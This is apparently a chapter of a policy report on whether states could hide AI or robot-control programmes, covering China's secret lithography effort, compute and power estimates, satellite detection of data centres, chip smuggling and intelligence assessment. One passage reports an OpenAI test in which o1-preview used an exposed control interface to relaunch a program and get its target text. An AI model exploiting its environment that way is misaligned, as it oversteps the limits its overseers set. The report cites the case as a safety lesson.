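The lithography project shows that a government can still hide work in an industry its opponents are watching. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory had built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Such machines use very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon, and the most advanced AI chips depend on them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

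ASML's machines fire a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light, then focus the light with mirrors that take months to produce. The Chinese team could generate the light by early 2025 but had not made a usable chip. Its machine nearly filled a factory floor, while ASML's are about as big as a school bus. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

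China had said years before that it wanted to make its own advanced chips, and only the EUV effort was secret. The public goal probably gave the EUV effort some cover, because outsiders expected Chinese companies to hire chip engineers and buy old equipment. China's large public humanoid robot industry could provide similar cover, since it already buys motors, records movements and trains models.

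Former ASML engineers did much of the essential work. Many had recently retired, so they still had technical knowledge but few professional ties to hold them back. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. He found former colleagues there who also had aliases, and was told to use those names at work. Huawei, which coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and institutes, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Some employees slept at work during the week, and teams on more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

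The project got parts by dismantling old ASML machines and buying second-hand components, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates took parts apart and put them back together, with a camera filming each desk. Secrecy helped because sellers might have refused to supply the parts, or governments might have blocked the sales, if they had known where the parts were going.

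The concealment seems to have worked for months after the machine was finished. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. He may still be right about commercial production, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on sale. Reuters reported in mid-2026 that the Chinese machine was still years from production.

Parts of the effort were public all along. A group led by ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Outsiders learned that a complete machine existed only when people with knowledge of the project told Reuters anonymously. The Chinese authorities did not comment and no independent engineer has inspected the machine, so its exact performance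 is uncertain.

### What secrecy costs

Separated teams repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose ten teams each find one trick a year that would save any team a week. Sharing the tricks would save 100 team-weeks a year instead of ten. Harris and Harris accept that security slows research and warn that too much could let China take the lead.

The Manhattan Project offers an example. Richard Feynman, who led a group doing calculations for the bomb at Los Alamos, recalled decades later that his young recruits solved three problems in nine months when nobody had told them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times as fast. This is one man's memory of one group, which also changed its methods in that time. But the recruits invented some of the new methods themselves, and Feynman thought they did so because they finally understood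 the purpose of the work.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a learning robot because such a robot improves with experience of many homes, as π0.5 did. A secret project could build mock kitchens on a military base, but it could not easily put its best robots in strangers' houses. It could train its model on recordings from ordinary commercial robots, although the model would then not learn from its own mistakes in the same places.

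Strict vetting and remote sites would also make recruitment difficult. Harris and Harris propose security that includes continuous monitoring and inspection of personal phones. They still expect many of the best researchers to join, because those researchers see the work as a calling. Money evidently helped in Shenzhen. China's recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000, plus help buying a home.

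A weapon also cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. Suppose a rival will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. It estimates 70 per cent, but a secret robot force has cut the actual chance to 40. The rival attacks, and the defender will probably win a war that an announcement could have prevented. A state can reduce this risk by showing what its robots do without revealing how they work, giving up some surprise for some deterrence.

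Safety may suffer most, because outsiders can't find a fault in a system they have never heard of. Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge handled uranium solutions without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for. Los Alamos had to send physicists to explain the danger, and Feynman had to insist that the plant's engineers learn enough to work safely.

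AI has already surprised its developers in a similar way. In one OpenAI test, the o1-preview model had to retrieve a piece of text from another program, which failed to start because of a bug. The model found a control interface that the testers had left exposed and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. Outsiders could learn from this case because OpenAI published it. Harris and Harris say researchers told them privately of many more.

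A secret project could still have internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board with legal power to block the training of a new model, internal auditors, and protection for whistleblowers. Technical staff could also lodge formal objections anonymously through a representative. The leadership would receive reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Secrecy need not slow such warnings. In its first year, the US government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence cut the time taken to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the government could withdraw any board member's security clearance, and outside scientists could not repeat the tests.

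### State projects on the public record

The best-known proposal for an American state project is public. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first among its recommendations. All 12 members voted for the report, which asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US defence supply system. The comparison with the Manhattan Project concerns urgency, and the proposal does not call for secrecy. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and compared it to the Apollo programme, which was public from the start.

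Kuiken put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). The higher figure is a tenth of the $300 billion that Harris and Harris cite for the cloud companies in 2025. Harris and Harris expect a national project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year and want private investors to pay for much of it. They suggest that the Department of Energy oversee the project, but most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run the work day to day. A government would find it hard to hide such a project completely, but it could hide the capabilities of what the companies built for it.

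The Chinese state has long backed AI research and announced much of it in advance. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) identified 30 Chinese institutes whose main work was brain-inspired AI, mapping the brain or linking brains to computers. One, a national laboratory in Hefei set up with China's major AI companies and Microsoft's research arm in Asia, included intelligent robots in its programme. In a survey of Chinese AI scientists, 74 per cent believed that brain-inspired research would lead to general AI. Today's leading models came from a different approach, so the study is better evidence of China's ambition than of a hidden lead.

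Laboratories with military links are partly visible too. NUDT, for example, has published robot research. The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI company, several times, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is not public, so the visits could have concerned a secret model, but they could just as well have been about buying a standard product.

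Specialists read the same Chinese documents in opposite ways. China's 2017 national AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030 and a "first-mover advantage". Hannas and Chang think that phrase suggests a country using an early lead in AI to improve its AI until nobody can catch up. Lovely sees the plan as normal industrial policy, because its target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry is far too small for a technology that would transform the world economy. Lovely's reading fits the target better, but the plan is too old to show what Chinese leaders have decided since systems like GPT-4 appeared.

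Kuiken said in May 2025 that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so. This may be a sensible precaution for a defence planner, but he is making an assumption about what he has not seen. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None supported another commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely argues that the report should have included solid evidence if any existed, but does not claim that China isn't racing. The commissioners received classified briefings and may know more than they published, but readers outside the government cannot check that.

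## Could a large programme be hidden?

A state would struggle to hide the data centre needed to train a leading general model from scratch, although it might hide the building's purpose. It could much more easily hide the training of a robot-control model built on an existing general model, mainly because this takes far fewer chips. A few hundred chips fit in one room, while more than a hundred thousand need large buildings, a power supply and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

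### How many chips, and how much power

The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (seconds × operations per second per chip)

Suppose a state trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. It wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The state then needs

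5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 145,000 chips

These chips draw about 200 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Training a robot-control model with 10²⁴ FLOP requires only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts.

The table also includes two real models for comparison. Its last column uses a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total power, the typical figure given in *Methodology*, Epoch AI's guide to how it studies data centres.

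| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general model (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | $6 billion |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19,000 | 27 MW | $800 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 2.3 MW | $70 million |
| Robot-control model (assumed) | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | $12 million |

The assumptions about chips are reasonable for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Its peak is almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes it runs at about a fifth of that. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI's usual allowances for servers, networking and cooling would raise that to between 1.5 and 1.7 kilowatts, so the estimate of 200 megawatts is slightly low. Newer chips do more work per watt and would reduce the total.

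The 10²⁴ FLOP figure for the robot model is also an assumption, and probably a generous one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (here, a small piece of an image, instruction or movement). At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with 5 billion weights, like π0.7, on 33 trillion tokens. Ten thousand hours of robot recordings, at 50 steps a second and 1,000 tokens a step, contain only 1.8 trillion tokens.

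A secret general model could be hard to detect by its size. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, yet 1,700 chips could have trained it in 100 days. The table excludes experiments and failed runs, which can use more compute than the final run. Even so, a state content to stay a few months behind the leaders would have far less to hide than one trying to overtake them.

Running the software could be harder to hide than training it. The 100,000 data-centre chips running software that might do more than a million office jobs would draw about 140 megawatts for as long as it worked. Robots that carry their own chips do not need such a data centre, but large numbers of them are also hard to hide.

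### What each stage leaves behind

The traces differ just as much outside the data centre.

| Trace | General model from nothing | Robot-control model built on an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Orders worth billions of dollars | One modest order |
| Buildings | A new campus, or much of an existing one | A room |
| Electricity | A substation and probably new power lines | An ordinary commercial supply |
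| Cooling | Rows of large fans or towers outdoors | Little that a satellite would show |
| Staff | Many scarce specialists | A small team, plus robot operators |
| Data collection | Text and images, mostly from the web | Thousands of hours of robot recordings |
| Robot parts | None for training | Enough for a few dozen test robots |
| Test grounds | None for training | Mock rooms, and outdoor sites for military tasks |

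*Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical student project by Cankaya from 2024, argues that a state might mask any one of these signs but that several together make large-scale training detectable. That is plausible for the first column, where a single campus produces most of the signs at once. The argument applies much less to the second column, because a small server room and a warehouse of robots look like those of thousands of ordinary businesses.

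Collecting robot data takes physical work, but not a huge amount. Twenty operators each recording four usable hours a day would collect 10,000 hours in 125 working days. Purchases might reveal a programme more readily than this work would. The PLA's $300,000 order for a system to gather and label humanoid training data is public because the PLA advertised it. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from a research group that has analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents, finds that the PLA is buying advanced American chips, as well as models that developers trained on American chips or distilled from American models. This is direct evidence that the PLA is building on existing models.

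Outdoor tests would be hard to interpret in satellite images. In the sharpest ones that Epoch AI uses, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so a standing humanoid fills only a few pixels and looks much like a soldier. Orders for parts for a few dozen test robots would not attract attention. Building an army of 100,000 humanoids would attract attention, because it would take about seven years of world production at the 2025 rate, and the three firms that make most of the ball screws would notice the orders.

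### Finding data centres from satellite images and permits

To find AI data centres, Epoch AI's researchers start with news reports, company announcements and earlier databases, then look for the sites in satellite images. They look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In the United States they also read building and air-quality permits, which can list every generator.

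Cooling is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team estimates power first and then works out compute and cost from it. The formula is

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. The 200-megawatt programme would therefore need about seven such towers, while the robot-control model would use less than 3 per cent of one fan's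 capacity.

Most of Epoch AI's estimates are rougher than that. The institute expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, so its estimate for a site that used 200 megawatts would usually be between about 140 and 280. Bigger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

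The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony. Researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because satellite images showed coloured streaks on its cooling fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves a coloured edge. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the first building's towers. A second building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so they did not yet count it as running at full capacity.

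By August 2026 the Horinger site had 170 megawatts of IT power and as much compute as 81,000 H100s. It could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about six months if its chips achieved the same share of their peak performance. But Huawei's chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, matching 145,000 H100s would take about 300 megawatts before cooling, so a secret programme would be more conspicuous if it relied on Chinese chips.

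Horinger was never a secret, so Epoch AI could use company disclosures and a local government notice as well as images. Builders of a secret site would publish nothing, but they would still have to clear land and pour concrete. At Horinger, that work began 20 months before the first building was running. A state could shorten that warning time by converting a building that already had enough power.

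### What the satellites miss

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the figure at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December it was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing compute is probably not secret, because the database gives priority to large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

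The gaps in public information are worst in China. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, because other Chinese sites were hard to verify from open sources. Local authorities in the United States often publish permits online, so Chinese analysts can learn more about American data centres from public documents than American analysts can about Chinese ones.

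Epoch AI lists two kinds of site that it can easily miss or misjudge. Data centres below 100 megawatts may never appear in the news, although together they could hold a lot of compute. Some Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as newer chips put out more heat in the same space.

Outsiders would find it hardest to see who uses the chips. Cloud companies rent out computers under contracts that are often secret, and a photograph of a cooling tower can't show which customer's model is training inside. A 200-megawatt site is also no longer unusual. The sites in Epoch AI's data range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems were doubling every 13 months, and Epoch AI later found that the record for a single site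 had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In a country with dozens of large AI data centres, a secret programme could occupy part of a publicly known one.

Ownership records can narrow the search. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in Chinese AI data centres had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. Investigators could start with these 88, but a tie may be only a supply contract and doesn't show that an organisation is running a secret project.

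### Chips that outsiders have lost track of

The smuggling of restricted American chips into China gives a rough measure of how much compute can move without foreign governments knowing where it goes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, used a model to estimate how many chips smugglers took into China in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). The evidence included reports from six news outlets and 132 online listings that CNAS found on three Chinese marketplaces.

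Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reaches a similar figure for 2024, about 169,000 chips. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smuggled chips in China had as much compute as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute.

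The interval is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and news reports describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI had to guess what share of all smuggled chips these reports covered, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, with 25 per cent as the middle value. Two alleged cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total. One is the $2.5 billion of servers in the American prosecution. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China. More recently, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported 2026 trade data that were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, but did not prove it.

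If the 660,000 figure is right, smuggled chips alone could supply the large training run more than four times over. But they are spread among many buyers, who mostly got them through brokers. Selling them is legal inside China, and some vendors advertise openly. The American government has lost track of these chips, but the Chinese government hasn't necessarily gathered them in one place. The smaller run, for the robot-control model, needs 290 chips, which could come from a single order. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

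Either China or the United States could find enough chips for the large run at home, without relying on smugglers, but it would have to take them from companies that were using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total. One analyst counted the work that Chinese AI systems do and arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, while a colleague who counted chips got 2.7 million. They didn't compare results until both had finished, although their errors may have cancelled out. The large run would take about 5 per cent of China's total and less than 3 per cent of the five million AI chips that Pruet and colleagues attribute to the United States.

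### Training across several sites

If a state could train one model at many small sites, no single site would need 200 megawatts. Training this way is difficult because the chips must all keep using the same version of the model's weights. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites combine their changes after every step.

If a model has a trillion weights, at two bytes each, each site must send about 2 terabytes per exchange. Over a link that carries a terabit a second, which is very fast for a long-distance connection, the exchange takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait for each exchange to finish, they are idle more than half the time. Engineers can compress the changes or combine them less often, but the copies of the model then drift apart between exchanges, and the finished model may be worse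 for the same amount of computing. Distance itself matters less, because light takes only about a hundredth of a second to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

China has a research network on roughly this scale. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, the Future Network Test Facility links 40 cities and is supposed to reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre services company, and its article gives no independent test of that figure. Efficiency also depends on the model, so a good result with a small model would be weak evidence of how efficient the network would be for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

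Using several sites also leaves more traces in total. If outsiders had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each of ten sites, they would notice at least one about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). They might not recognise it as part of a larger programme, though, and they would almost certainly not find all ten. Training across sites therefore makes it harder to judge a programme's size from images, even if it slows the programme down.

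### The Beijing military complex

China is building a high-security military complex south-west of central Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres (600 hectares), roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times reported signs of underground construction. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests in the post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data centre for training AGI.

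Webster argues that the site would suit such a project because it has room for a very large campus, its official purpose explains the heavy security, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly disguise the heat. Webster also thinks that training works best on a single campus because of delays between distant sites. These points show at most that the complex could hold a data centre. A military command centre, which Webster considers likely to be there in any case, would also need space, guards and underground rooms, so these features are almost no evidence that the complex holds a data centre too.

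Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, after what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government with a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but the lack of evidence can't support the theory, because a complex with no data centre would look the same. ChatGPT generated the post's picture of excavators, so it isn't evidence either.

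Thermal images and a careful count of substations could settle much of the question, because an underground data centre still needs a power supply and somewhere to put its heat. If it released 200 megawatts into a lake holding a million cubic metres of water, a volume chosen only for illustration, the water would warm by about 4 °C a day at first. The lake would stay noticeably warmer than others nearby even once evaporation removed heat as fast as the data centre added it. Such evidence would be more useful than any argument about how convenient the location is, but it would not rule out a few hundred chips in a basement.

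### How much could escape a strict search

The most detailed published plan for finding hidden chips is *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor, gives the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from chip designers and factories would lead to many of the others. The group calculates that a state that cheated by using the remaining 1.5 per cent to build a military AI would need more than ten years to reach runaway improvement and a decisive strategic advantage.

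The 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast for an agreement that does not exist, and it assumes wide access to records and buildings. Without such an agreement, the best public database covers less than half of the world's AI compute. The figure also looks optimistic because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, twice the share that the plan expects to lose. However, the world's stock of chips is growing fast. If it grew tenfold before an agreement began, those smuggled chips would fall to 0.3 per cent of the total, and the plan would depend mainly on tracking new chips.

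Even 1.5 per cent would have equalled about 330,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough to finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in around 44 days. According to the plan, the hidden project would still fall behind because everyone else would have 65 times as much compute. This is a reasonable argument about superintelligence, where the danger comes from being far ahead. It is less reassuring about robot software that only has to match humans, because a state might gain a good deal from a secret version for its armed forces even if open projects elsewhere were just as capable.

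The 290 chips for a robot-control model would be about 0.001 per cent of the world's stock, far too few for any search of this kind to find. People are harder to replace than chips. In a discussion of a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for an international halt to superintelligence, one participant argued that few people know how to build the most advanced models and that many of them would be under social pressure not to join a secret project. Adapting an existing model requires more common skills, so that pressure would matter less. But even a small programme has employees and suppliers who know about it. People with knowledge of the Shenzhen project, not satellite images, revealed that China had built a lithography machine.

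## How do governments assess programmes they are not told about?

Governments look for the traces a hidden programme would leave, compare the possible explanations and estimate how likely each is. They rarely get proof, and often work with clues such as a tender for robot training data or a scientist who has stopped publishing. An all-source assessment combines public clues like these with intercepted messages, satellite images and reports from spies.

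### Choosing the question and the signs

An assessment needs a question that evidence could answer. "Is China ahead in robotics?" is too vague. "Has the PLA trained a model that can learn most warehouse jobs from spoken instructions?" is better, because somebody with enough access could check.

Even a precise question may have no answer yet. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's national estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s, distinguished facts that are knowable but poorly known from matters that nobody can know because the other side has not made up its mind. Better spying could establish whether a secret data centre exists, but no spy can report whether China's leaders will start a crash programme next year if they haven't decided. Even the developers of a new AI model can't be sure what it will do until they have trained it.

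Analysts then list indicators, the signs they would expect to see if the answer were yes. Writing the list before looking at the evidence helps, because almost any fact can seem suspicious afterwards. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, also tells analysts to name the signs that would change their judgment.

Ready-made lists of indicators exist for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found none for general AI, because specialists don't agree on the goal and nobody has reached it. A list for a secret robot-control model might include bulk orders for motion-capture suits, mock warehouses on military land and servers with no outside connection, though each of these could have an innocent explanation.

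### Four kinds of intelligence

| Type | Where it comes from | What it could show about AI | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Agents, defectors and other informants | A project's purpose and how well it is going | Anything the source's job doesn't reveal |
| Signals | Intercepted messages and data taken from networks | Plans, chip orders and test results | Work on isolated networks |
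| Imagery | Satellites and aircraft | Buildings, power supply and cooling | Which model the chips are training |
| Open-source | Anything public or on sale | Tenders, papers and job advertisements | Whatever an organisation doesn't publish |

Human sources can explain what a government intends, which photographs cannot show. However, a source may not know what the work is for, just as most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Informants may also invent information for money or repeat a story that their own government wants foreigners to believe.

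Signals intelligence could produce the most complete answer. A spy agency that got into a laboratory's network could read the test results, or copy the model's weights and run its own tests. This is much harder if the laboratory isolates its network.

Imagery is most useful for large data centres. Open sources are cheap and legal, and outsiders can sometimes check them, so most of what the public knows about military AI in China comes from them.

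### Reading the PLA's contracts

An army that wants companies to bid for its work has to tell them what it needs. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese.

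The requests indicate what the PLA thinks it lacks. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One described a system for controlling more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it considers its officers weak at this. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons.

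Award notices give a better idea of what the PLA bought. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 of them from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, averaging about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts account for roughly a thousandth of that spending or less.

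Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, but state companies and research institutes with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. Norinco, which makes the Fuxi humanoid, was among the three state companies with the most contracts. An analyst who watched only the traditional arms makers would see most of the biggest suppliers but miss most of the others.

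There were 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 per cent. The rise could reflect more buying or only that more awards were published.

Neither study includes classified documents, so both leave out the contracts most likely to belong to a secret programme. Probasco and colleagues also exclude most requests for robots, which they plan to cover later. The Reuters review of humanoid purchases partly fills that gap, but it draws on far fewer documents. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so other researchers would struggle to check the findings. If the PLA removed the documents because foreigners were reading them, later studies will have fewer to draw on. That secrecy would also make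 it harder for the PLA to attract commercial companies that had never worked for it, which was largely why it published such detailed requests.

### Papers, patents and job moves

Scientific papers can show who is working on a subject long before a product is on sale. Hannas and colleagues built a prototype warning system, called a watchboard, to follow China's progress towards general AI. It searches for a list of terms in the team's own database, a large collection of academic papers, and news and other websites. They expected the list to settle at between 100 and 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists. They describe one success and one failure.

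The successful case was Xiamen University, which a 2017 survey had dropped from a list of general AI projects after a scheme to build an artificial brain there ended in 2011. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues found that the university had a new AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or tenure-track posts. Its researchers had also written many papers with the main Chinese AI companies, including 93 with Tencent. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the university was returning to general AI, but they didn't find a major programme under way, so they had learned more about its intentions than its abilities.

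The analysts missed Wuhan, where the evidence was stronger. One school at Wuhan University had ranked first in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020. Two professors at another university in the city had received unusually large state grants for brain research, which the team had noticed but treated as outliers. The larger grant, $10.2 million, was nearly 90 times the average and more than all 69 grants in the team's 2018 figures combined. The team also missed the AI computing centre that Wuhan opened in May 2021. Nobody had hidden any of this, and the analysts already had the grant figures, but they had no reason to connect them with Wuhan.

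A count of papers is also a poor measure of quality. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which later produced some of China's strongest models, did not exist when the study came out in July 2022, so no list of established institutes could have included them.

Patents contain technical detail, but patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, which is longer than most AI models stay competitive. Governments can also keep military patents secret. The published patents on lithography light sources, for example, did not reveal the machine in Shenzhen.

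Job moves are quicker to notice. If ten specialists in robot hands left different companies for one institute that sells nothing, an analyst would want to know why. A single move is much weaker evidence, because people change jobs for many reasons. A programme can also hide its recruits' identities, as the Shenzhen laboratory did with false names.

### When scientists go quiet

How much Georgy Flyorov could infer in 1942 from the missing papers on nuclear fission depends on a ratio:

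chance of the clue if the programme exists ÷ chance of the clue if it doesn't

Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that journals would stop publishing fission research if a secret bomb project existed, and only a 5 per cent chance if it did not. The silence would then be 18 times as likely with a project as without one, which makes it strong evidence of a project. Flyorov also had to consider that the war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. But fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and its best-known researchers in two countries had stopped publishing at the same time.

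The same inference is much weaker for today's leading AI models because companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how models improve with scale in 2022. Developers have disclosed very little since. If 80 per cent of ordinary laboratories would be quiet anyway, the ratio falls from 18 to about 1.1 and silence is almost worthless as evidence. Robotics researchers still publish more, so a sudden silence from a leading robotics group would be more informative, though the group might only be preparing a product.

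### Testing a rival's models

A government can test a rival's software directly if the rival releases it. Its engineers can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and give it the same tests as domestic models. They can then look up when a domestic model first reached the same score. If a Chinese model released in April matches an American one from the previous August, it is eight months behind.

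The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this assessment. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because a developer can choose tests that suit its model, but the disagreement also shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests.

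CAISI (2026) judged in July that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but was still behind the best American models. CAISI then gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent, higher than GLM-5.2's, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the stages of building a cyberattack.

Tests of a rival country's released models show only the minimum it can do, because it decides what to release. CAISI would measure the same steady eight-month lag even if the rival were running a better model on a military base.

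The tests are also limited in subject. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but not on controlling a robot. A government that wanted to know how well a rival's robots worked would need to buy some and test them in unfamiliar places, such as a new kitchen.

A stock-market listing can give analysts another way to watch a developer. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025. This revenue is less than 2 per cent of the $6 billion that a site for a very large training run might cost. If Z.ai were found to be training on that scale, analysts would ask who was paying. The money need not have come from the army, because investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion by July 2026 and it could have raised the money from them.

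### Comparing rival explanations

Suppose an analyst learns that the PLA has ordered labelled recordings of humanoid movements. The order fits both a secret attempt to build a general model from scratch and a small project to adapt an existing one. ODNI requires analysts to consider other plausible explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. A table like this one helps to separate clues that favour one explanation from clues that fit them all.

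| Clue | If the PLA is adapting a public model | If it is building a general model from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A small order for robot recordings | Expected | Expected |
| Servers for an isolated network | Expected | Expected |
| Billions of dollars of chips leave the civilian market | Surprising | Expected |
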